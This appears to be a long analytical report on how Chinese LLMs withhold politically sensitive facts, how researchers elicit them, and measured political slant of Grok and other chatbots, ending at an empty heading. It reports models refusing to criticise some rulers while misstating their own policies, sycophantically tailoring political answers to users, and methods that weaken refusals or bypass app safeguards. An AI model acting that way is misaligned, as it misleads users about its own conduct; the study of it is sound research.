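The most direct way to show that a model withholds a fact is to get the model to state that fact without being told it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using two Qwen3 models and 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

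To list the facts that a full answer should contain, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times. They used other models to break the answers into single statements and check them, then kept those that appeared at least three times. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the facts included his role in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, and that it was influenced by Charter 77, an earlier Czechoslovak document.

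Each Qwen model then answered each question ten times. A fact counted as known if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. Without special treatment, Qwen3-32B stated 68.8 percent of the facts and contradicted 22.2 percent. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated only 26.5 percent and contradicted 43.8 percent.

The researchers then tried several ways of getting more honest answers:

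| Approach | Facts stated by Qwen3-32B | Facts stated by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instructions to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Accurate answers on other subjects placed before the question | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Continuing a text outside the usual chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Extra training in honesty on other subjects | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Changes that weaken refusal or strengthen truthfulness inside the model | 84.9–85.7% | 39.5–42.5% |
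| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Telling the smaller model to be truthful had almost no effect, while extra training in honesty nearly tripled the share of facts it stated. The training examples did not cover the sensitive subjects, so they could not have taught the model those facts. The model probably did not pick them up indirectly from a Western model either, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than those written by a Western one.

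Several of the methods seem to work more by disrupting the models' tendency to withhold facts than by encouraging honesty. Placing ordinary conversations before the question also made answers more truthful, even when those conversations had nothing to do with truthfulness, and so did some extra training on everyday instructions.

A model might guess some of these facts, such as that videos of a police operation in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, but guessing would not produce the link between Charter 08 and Charter 77. Guessing would also tend to produce contradictions, whereas the better methods mostly reduced them.

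The results also held for larger models. The best method for each model raised the share of facts stated from 26.1 to 92.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1, from 41.3 to 91.7 percent for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 39.5 to 80.5 percent for Qwen3.5, the largest of the three Qwen models in the study.

The censored models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented its answers as another model's work, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 percent of the untruthful ones and only 8.3 percent of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged 95.5 percent of the untruthful answers, but also 29.0 percent of the truthful ones. It did worse than chance when asked directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate.

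This is some evidence that the models have learned the truth, but it would be stronger if they stated the missing facts. A model might have learned that answers resembling government press releases are often unreliable, and flag them without knowing what really happened.

### Why the 90 questions cannot measure what is missing

Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer 960 questions five times each, and scored a false answer at about 0, a refusal at 50 and a true answer at 100. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest averages, so the questions are not a random sample of censored subjects. They set ten of the 100 aside for tuning their methods.

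A question that the model refused five times would average 50, while one with four false answers and one true answer would average 20. The method therefore favoured questions with a mixture of false and true answers over questions the model always refused. The researchers preferred this mixture because it made the techniques easier to compare. A true answer also suggests that the model has learned at least something about the subject.

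The researchers also asked the model that wrote the questions to choose the best-known aspects of each subject. Thousands of pages may describe a famous event, and some are likely to escape even a thorough filter. Facts about an obscure local protest would be much easier to remove. The study therefore shows that Chinese models withhold knowledge, sometimes a lot of it, but it does not measure what share of all politically sensitive facts they lack.

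Even with the best methods, DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned 4.4 percent of the facts, MiniMax-M2.5 6.1 percent and Qwen3.5 12.2 percent. The models might lack these facts, or a better method might bring them out. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini failed to repeat 1.4 percent of the facts from its own earlier answers.

### Recognising a subject and knowing about it

Frank examined the internal activity of nine open-weight models to test whether they recognised politically sensitive questions. A probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, separated questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from similar questions on other subjects with perfect accuracy. But it did equally well at separating food from technology and at learning randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of internal values and only 48 questions, a classifier can fit almost any division.

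Frank therefore trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. Across eight models, average accuracy was between 94 and 100 percent. The models seem to represent political sensitivity as something these subjects share, so the probes did more than memorise individual topics.

The models answered the same questions very differently. Frank had people review 32 answers in Chinese from each of four models. The reviewers classed 94 percent of Qwen2.5's answers as propaganda and 3 percent as accurate. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, they classed 88 percent as accurate and none as propaganda. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

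The language of the question also mattered. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused questions in Chinese about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its English answers show that it has learned about these subjects, so it withholds what it knows when it refuses in Chinese. The newest Qwen models gave official answers in both languages, so comparing the two doesn't show whether they lack the facts or withhold them.

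Frank argues that post-training teaches models how to respond to sensitive subjects without removing what they know. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces part of that response to small groups of components that trigger a refusal when the model recognises a subject. But recognising a subject is weak evidence of knowing much about it. A model whose only training data on Falun Gong was official denunciations could recognise the name and still know very little about the movement.

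Changing the models' internal activity gave mixed results. Frank removed the pattern associated with political sensitivity from three models and compared 32 answers before and after. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from six to four. This change is too small to support the claim that the models answer correctly once the censorship is gone. The same treatment made Qwen3-8B replace Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The model may store a subject's sensitivity together with facts about it, so that removing the sensitivity also damages the facts.

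Other evidence suggests that post-training changed how an earlier Qwen model treats these subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 from before post-training to reproduce the post-trained version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on questions sensitive in China. In a similar pair of Llama 2 models, the match held on those questions. The researchers say the results are consistent with a change during post-training but do not show that anyone intended it.

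### Comparing the probability of true and false sentences

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can also test it without asking for an answer, by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a true sentence than to a false one. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) compared each of 31 facts about sensitive Chinese subjects with false alternatives in this way.

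For each sentence, Sanchez added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The margin is the total for the true sentence minus the total for the most probable false one:

margin = log P(true sentence) − log P(most probable false sentence)

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true sentence than to the closest false alternative. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a true sentence about the government deploying troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square had a margin of +17.96. With natural logarithms, that makes the true sentence about 63 million times as likely as the closest false alternative. The ratio is so large because small differences multiply across a sentence. In a 20-token sentence, making each token about two and a half times as likely would produce a ratio of this size.

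Another true sentence, about China censoring discussion of the massacre, had a margin of −17.56, meaning that the model preferred a false alternative, such as that Chinese schools discuss the events openly. Sanchez found a similar pattern elsewhere, with the model preferring the truth for eight of nine neutral facts but only one of five provocative ones. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it when the framing becomes more hostile.

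The evidence supports that conclusion only weakly. The two Tiananmen sentences state different facts, so a model could have learned about the troops without learning about the later censorship. A fair test of framing would state the same fact once in neutral language and once in hostile language.

Sentence length can also distort the margin, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. If a true sentence has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, its total is −40. A false sentence with 12 tokens averaging −2.5 has a total of −30. The margin would be −10, even though the true sentence has the higher average log-probability per token.

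The biggest difficulty is that Qwen3-8B-Base has not been post-trained, so training in refusal or propaganda cannot explain its preferences. They could come from the pretraining text, including any censorship of it, or from how Sanchez worded the sentences. Comparing the model with a non-Chinese base model would help to separate these explanations, but Sanchez tested only Qwen3 models.

Sanchez also trained a small add-on to make the models prefer 15 of the true sentences. It raised the share of other true sentences they preferred from about 6.5 percent to between 11 and 39 percent, depending on the model and the add-on's design. The add-on may have exposed some hidden knowledge, but it could also have learned to prefer sentences critical of the Chinese government in general.

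### What seems to be withheld and what may be absent

Evidence of withheld knowledge is strongest for the Tiananmen crackdown. It includes GLM-Z1's answers in English and Qwen3-8B-Base's preference for three of Sanchez's four true sentences on the subject. The evidence is also good for Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B's answers to questions about Uyghur culture usually state that the government protects it, but in other formats the model describes restrictions on language and religious practice. Qwen3-8B-Base also prefers the true sentence about mass detention, by a margin of +6.92.

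The results for Tibet and COVID-19 are less clear. The base model's margin is barely positive for the neutral sentence about Tibet (+0.27) and negative for the next one (−8.48). On COVID-19, even the neutral sentence has a negative margin (−9.77). The pretraining data may have gaps on these topics, but each margin depends on the wording of one sentence, and the origin of the pandemic is disputed.

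Invented answers, such as the one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, are not reliable evidence that a model lacks the facts. Qwen3-8B also invented answers about Tiananmen after Frank interfered with its internal activity, although the base version favored true sentences about the subject.

Censored models are more likely to lack facts about censorship itself, because censors who remove an article also have a reason to remove reports of the removal. The base model's margins on internet censorship fit this, with a neutral sentence at only +0.49 and the other three negative. But foreign writing describes Chinese censorship in detail, so a developer would also have to leave out much of that writing for a model to lack these facts.

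Filtering before pretraining should most affect what models know about obscure events. If a filter catches 98 percent of the pages on forbidden subjects, 20,000 of a million pages about Tiananmen would remain, which is plenty to learn from, but only one of 50 pages about a village protest is likely to remain. Pan and Xu asked models about several small protests, including one in a village in Xiamen in 2013, but did not try to draw out withheld facts. Casademunt and colleagues did try, but chose famous subjects. There is therefore the least evidence on whether models lack or withhold facts about obscure events, where the facts are most likely to be missing.

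Newer models may have larger gaps in their knowledge. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 announcement by China's internet regulator that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, but the version they tested was from 2023. Most of the Chinese models in these studies also came out before the national standard on filtering training data took effect in November 2025.

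### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could settle the question for a given filter by training matched models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with biological knowledge and also included versions that received safeguards in post-training.

A political version would need four models, all built from the same collection of web pages:

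| | No training in censorship afterwards | Training in censorship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | States the facts | Withholds facts that researchers can draw out |
| Text filtered by China's rules | Lacks the facts that the filter removed | Lacks those facts and withholds others |

The questions should cover famous and obscure events in both Chinese and English. If the methods that worked on Qwen3 brought out facts from the unfiltered, censored model but not from either filtered one, researchers would know the methods can tell whether a model is withholding facts or lacks them. Researchers could then use these methods on commercial Chinese models with more confidence.

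Measuring how quickly a model relearns a subject takes fewer resources and works on models that already exist. A model whose knowledge of the subject was suppressed should recover it with a little extra training, while a model that never learned it should take longer. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model with knowledge suppressed after training recovered it within 50 training steps, using 13 million tokens on the subject, while a model trained on strictly filtered text needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. *DETER* (2026) also found that medical knowledge suppressed after training came back quickly at first.

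To apply this to Qwen, researchers could retrain it on half of the facts about an event and test it on the other half, which the training text must not contain. They would also need to run the same test on a matched model known to lack the facts, to tell whether Qwen recovered them unusually fast.

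## Measured political slant of Grok and its American rivals

Musk complained in 2025 that Grok leaned left and promised to retrain it, and in 2026 his company advertised it as the only "non-woke" AI. Researchers and journalists have tested Grok's politics in several ways, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some evaluations place Grok in the left-leaning majority of models, while another found that it was the only one of eight models that leaned right.

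### What American readers saw in 2025

In the largest test, *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as birthright citizenship and school vouchers. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgments of slant. The readers did not know which model wrote each answer, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

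On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and Google's as the least slanted. Readers of both parties saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning.

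These results appeared in May 2025, a month before Musk announced his plan to rewrite Grok's training text, so they provide a rough baseline for Grok. The team ran the test again late that summer, and this time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, as Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture*.

That is the opposite of what Musk wanted, but Grok could have taken first place because OpenAI's models moved towards the centre, not because Grok moved left. The researchers also gave every model a system prompt they had written themselves, so the test probably left out the political instructions that xAI was giving Grok on X. The test could still have detected a change in training. If xAI had retrained Grok on rewritten text by then, the effect was too weak for readers to place Grok to the right of its rivals.

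Readers' impressions are also an imperfect measure, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. Westwood and colleagues tried to limit this problem by asking the models mostly about values. An Alibaba model, for example, argued that abolishing the death penalty "shows that human life is always valuable", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers called that answer left-leaning, a judgment no fact could disprove. The ratings are also more credible because Democrats, who had less reason to object, often saw the same slant as Republicans.

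### What new instructions did to Grok's answers

The New York Times tested the instructions that xAI gave the public version of Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for software developers, and recreated older versions of the chatbot by adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

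One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May 2025, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk responded by complaining about "legacy media". With a prompt from early July that encouraged politically incorrect claims, Grok linked the left to more violent incidents, a shift in the direction Musk wanted.

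The Times found that Grok's answers shifted to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. People who complain about "woke" AI usually have social issues in mind, so the instructions seem to have worked least well on the subjects that bothered Musk most. There were exceptions. Grok's answer about the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to only two on 11 July.

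The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the rightward shift, but little evidence about Grok's training, since the reporters changed the instructions and not the model. According to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*, later edits moved the answers back towards neutral, so the shift may not have lasted.

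### Thirty words on each issue

The Washington Post ran its own test in June 2026, three months after xAI had begun calling Grok "non-woke". Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, took the questions from Westwood and colleagues and asked six models to answer each in no more than 30 words. He read the answers and marked whether each gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of wholly left-leaning answers for each model:

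| Model | Wholly left-leaning answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Grok gave more wholly right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. It was somewhat to the right of most rivals but still leaned left overall. Some of the differences between models are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean that Grok and Claude differed by one answer.

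OpenAI said it could not replicate the results, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit does make it harder to present two sides, and Westwood and colleagues had allowed longer answers. But Gemini included both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same limit, so the limit alone did not make the other models one-sided. Schaul also had each model answer every question five times, and the balance of left and right stayed fairly stable.

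Grok took a wholly right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's public views. The Decoder concludes that someone probably intervened on purpose, at least on certain topics. That is possible, but one match is weak evidence. With some 30 topics tested, there is a good chance that at least one answer would match the owner's views by coincidence, and Grok could have learned this position from the web, where it is common.

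### Whom to vote for

The most lopsided results came just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. Convovo gave the models only the name of the race and instructed them to name one candidate without hedging. It ran the test on 21 October through the companies' APIs, with web search available to both models, and asked about every race three times, as 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

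| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Picks of a Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Picks of a Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidates | 24 | 13 |
| Share of two-party picks | 91.7% Republican | 97.4% Democratic |

The headline percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. Grok chose a Republican in 66 percent of all answers, and GPT chose a Democrat in 75 percent.

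Local politics often did not change which party's candidate the models picked. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Grok was less consistent, picking the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. Parikh noticed that Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

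A forced choice exaggerates small preferences, though. Suppose a model rates one party's candidates at 55 out of 100 and the other's at 45 in every race. If it has to pick one candidate per race, it will pick the first party's in all 479, and so would a model that rated them at 95 and 5. Convovo's test therefore measures how consistently each model leans, but not how strongly.

OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface (API) and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo's results support the claim about ChatGPT, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the question. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the apps, and these largely matched the earlier picks. Companies also build products on the API, so its answers can reach voters who never open ChatGPT. SpaceXAI did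 not respond to TechCrunch in time.

### Where Grok's Republican picks came from

The models' searches also differed along party lines. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of Grok's answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent, and X in 41 percent. Nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia also appeared in Grok's answers. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It sometimes searched only for the Democrat, whereas Grok was more likely to look up both candidates.

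Spektrum's *GPT für Demokraten, Grok für Republikaner* attributes the slant of both models to their choice of sources and topics. That explanation does not fit GPT's results in a follow-up that Parikh ran at TechCrunch's request. He turned off web search and gave the models the names of the candidates in 30 races. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Because GPT had no search results, its preference probably comes from the model itself. Parikh said "it's in the weights", which could mean that the preference comes from either pretraining or post-training.

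Grok, by contrast, refused to choose in 27 of the 30 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Convovo then extended the test to all 479 races, again with search off and with each candidate's name and party in the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

Parikh concluded that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that decides its answers. The drop in Republican picks suggests that they depended on something in the first set-up, but the follow-up both removed search and supplied names and party labels. Grok may have refused because it had no current information about the candidates. It may equally have refused because the labels turned the question into an open choice between Republicans and Democrats, which post-training could have taught it to avoid. To separate these explanations, Convovo would need to compare four versions of the question,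 with and without search and with and without names. It did run one without either, but a model that cannot search may not know who is standing. The most useful addition would be a version that keeps search on and supplies the names.

Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (some 900 words) of text that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called this text potentially "hidden instructions". It might cover which sources Grok should trust, or only how to use the search tool. If it was mainly about the tool, it could have changed when Convovo turned search off, which would be a third difference between the two tests.

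So the Republican picks could come from the pages Grok found, from instructions nobody outside the company has seen, or from training. Even a slant that enters through search may start in training, because a model has to learn what to search for. A Grok trained to treat immigration and crime as the main issues would find different pages from a GPT trained to look up abortion, even if neither had a list of approved sites.

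The Post tested Grok 4.3, while Convovo tested Grok 4.7, which has a new and larger base model. They also asked different questions, and a model can give left-leaning arguments about taxes and still recommend a Republican. Grok may lean left by default and turn right once it searches, but these two results don't establish that.

### The New York Times as Grok's main newspaper

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) found a different pattern in Grok's sources in a larger study of AI searches, *Inside AI's election news diet*. They asked five models one simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They collected more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race and day, and recorded what the models searched for and cited.

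Grok used The New York Times more than any other news outlet, even though its prompt once included an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. GPT used the Associated Press most, Claude used Yahoo and Gemini used PBS, the American public broadcaster. Grok also searched more widely than the others, looking up candidates, issues and how to vote. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6 percent.

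These findings don't contradict Convovo's, because a voter guide, a campaign group and X are not news outlets. Grok could use the Times more than any other newspaper and still retrieve the conservative voter guide in many of its searches. Miyazaki and Thompson also let the model decide what a voter needed to know, while Convovo required it to name a candidate. Asking for a recommendation may well lead Grok to pages that make them, which are often partisan.

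Citations are only a rough guide to slant, because Grok might cite the Times for the date of a debate or to disagree with the paper. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that xAI has cut Grok off from mainstream reporting. Retrieval also varied widely between models, with most pairs sharing less than a tenth of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day.

### Refusing to criticise foreign rulers

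American models also treat some governments more gently than others, although nobody is known to have ordered it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that models refused requests more often when they concerned countries with restrictive speech laws. In March 2026 the board asked ten models, eight of them American, to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. It sent the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, and switched off the cloud providers' content filters.

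Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five flyers the board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Xi, but it wrote all those about the president of Turkey, which the board counts among the restrictive countries. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for flyers or poems.

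All the companies, including xAI, tell users not to break local laws, so that rule alone cannot explain why only some models refuse. The models' own explanations are also unreliable. Some refusals included a claim that the model had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Trump.

The refusals do not seem to reflect sympathy for the rulers. When the board asked for opinions, the models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but mostly because protesters there could face legal or physical danger. Developers may have trained these models to be cautious about risk in general, and that caution would protect the governments that punish critics most harshly. The board says it cannot determine the cause, which could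 be the training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Osmonbekov adds that there is no evidence that Beijing manipulated the American companies' models.

### Why the results differ

These tests gave Grok different tasks and judged different parts of its answers:

| Test | What Grok had to do | Who or what decided the result | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | Answer questions of policy and values | American readers | Left-leaning |
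| New York Times, 2025 | Answer survey questions under successive prompts | Changes between versions | Over half of answers moved right, a third left |
| Washington Post, 2026 | Answer in 30 words | A reporter, by hand | Left more often than right |
| Convovo, 2026 | Search, then name a candidate | The candidate's party | Strongly Republican |
| Oversight Board, 2026 | Write criticism of governments | Software, checked by people | No refusals |

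Developers often test their own models with prompt pairs, and Anthropic reported a score of 94 percent for Claude on one such test. But a model can argue both sides of a policy equally well and still choose the same party whenever it must pick one, so a company's report of excellent balance and a forced-choice test's finding of a strong lean can both be correct.

Results also depend on who grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two AI models graded the same pairs of answers differently because Claude put more weight on whether both sides got equally substantial and well-presented answers. Hall found that AI graders often disagree with human readers about slant. Some tests also combine slant with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum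 AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, including Grok, and found that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90 percent of the time. Nearly 36 percent of those answers contained a factual error, but the 90 percent figure does not show how many were politically slanted.

A model's answers can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, not including Grok, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive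 Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. On a smaller set of questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Part of the imbalance arises because a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has little room to move further left. The researchers accept that the left lean is real, but a model that a newspaper has labelled left-wing may still give quite different political answers to a user who mentions being conservative. If Grok adapts to its users in the same way, its public replies on X could lean further right than its test answers because of who asks.

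### Scores and intentions

A company's stated aims are a poor guide to its model's measured slant. The social network Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers to the Post were wholly left-leaning. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to be objective, but one of its models picked Democrats almost every time it named a major-party candidate. Anyone who inferred the two companies' aims from these answers would probably get them wrong.

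xAI may have tried to change Grok's training data even though Grok gave left-leaning answers in 2025 and 2026, because the attempt could have failed or later training could have undone it. xAI also may not have intended Grok's Republican picks, since nobody outside the company knows what the extra 1,240 tokens contain or why Grok searches as it does. The New York Times could connect some of Grok's answers to its owner's wishes because it had xAI's prompts and their dates, but outsiders have no comparable record of changes to Grok's training data.

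## Grokipedia and other owner-controlled encyclopedias as training sources

Outsiders cannot inspect the text that xAI trains Grok on, but they can read Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes. It is the closest public example of the rewritten knowledge that Musk promised in 2025. It could also become training data for Grok or other companies' models, because developers rely heavily on encyclopedias.

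### Why encyclopedias count for more than their size

Wikipedia became a key source for training chatbots because it offers a vast amount of well-constructed prose with few restrictions on use, as TribLive noted when Grokipedia launched. It also covers almost every subject and contains little spam, and many other websites copy its articles.

Developers often train a model on Wikipedia's text more than once. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and made up 3 percent of its weighted training mix. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 9 billion of them from Wikipedia, so it went through Wikipedia about three times. A false sentence in Wikipedia therefore had about three times as many chances to influence the model as a false sentence on a page the model saw once.

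Quality filters built on Wikipedia would probably rate Grokipedia highly too, because it has the same format and shares much of the same text.

### How Grokipedia is written and who can change it

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12 percent as many as English Wikipedia. xAI seems to have started with popular subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) calculated in *What did Elon change?* that the matching Wikipedia articles drew about 69 percent of English Wikipedia's page views that month. By August 2026 Grokipedia had more than 6 million articles, according to its home page.

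Readers can highlight a passage in an article and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects, but they cannot edit the article themselves. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that a typical decision took about three minutes in the first few months. They collected 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and found that xAI's automated accounts had made 57.8 percent of them. Thirteen people had made 42.6 percent of the rest.

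In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage complained that Grok had strained to present a conservative viewpoint and had filled his entry with disinformation. Grok later removed a passage about a dispute that Savage said had never happened. Its written explanation, reproduced in Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), cited his own blog post as reliable because he was the subject of the article. The correction was right, but a politician could try the same thing to remove a true and embarrassing story.

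xAI can also change the whole encyclopedia at once. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, after which the public log listed many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the articles still contained the changes. Then, around 24 April, the editing stopped. SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time in June, and readers' requests to add this to its article went unanswered. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the pause and found no changes to the text.

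Updates resumed in late September, when Grok began rechecking some articles and handling readers' suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). DiResta and Robertson had found no public explanation for the pause. Grokipedia readers who dislike a change can only ask Grok to review it, whereas Wikipedia editors can see who made a change and reverse it.

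### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8 percent of Grokipedia in its first days and compared it with Wikipedia. They split the articles into short passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the two encyclopedias' passages were. Identical text would score 1. About 56 percent of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These articles scored 0.90 on average, and the rest averaged 0.77.

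These scores don't measure the share of copied words, since two people writing independently about the same bridge would also produce similar passages. But some copying is obvious. Both encyclopedias describe an Indian power station with the same grammatical error, "Commissioned on 1996", although Grokipedia's article has no notice crediting Wikipedia.

Articles on elected officials and controversial subjects were less similar to their Wikipedia counterparts than other articles were. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, particularly those on biography, politics, society and history. Politics therefore makes up a larger share of what Grok changed than of the encyclopedia as a whole.

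Grokipedia also cites different sources:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite at least one source on their blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that score at least 0.6 out of 1 on outside reliability ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |
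| Academic sites among the 100 most-cited | 2 | 19 |

The first three rows are based on the standards of Wikipedia, the encyclopedia Grokipedia was meant to correct, and Triedman does contract work for Wikipedia's parent organisation. But the outside ratings give similar results. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are a tiny part of Grokipedia's citations.

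Many of Grokipedia's most-cited websites are academic, which counts in its favour, but later work weakens this evidence. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 heavily revised articles, collected in September 2026, and classified almost 600,000 citations individually. Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic and journalistic sources, and more on think tanks, campaign groups and user-generated content. The two studies covered different articles and versions of Grokipedia, and a count of the most-cited websites does not show how often an encyclopedia cites academic work overall.

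Mohammadi and Yasseri studied nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). In Mehdizadeh and colleagues' summary of the results, about a third of Grokipedia's versions closely resembled Wikipedia's, while Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. The rewritten articles had fewer references per word. On religion, history, and literature and art, they cited news outlets further to the right.

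### Liberals to the left, conservatives to the right

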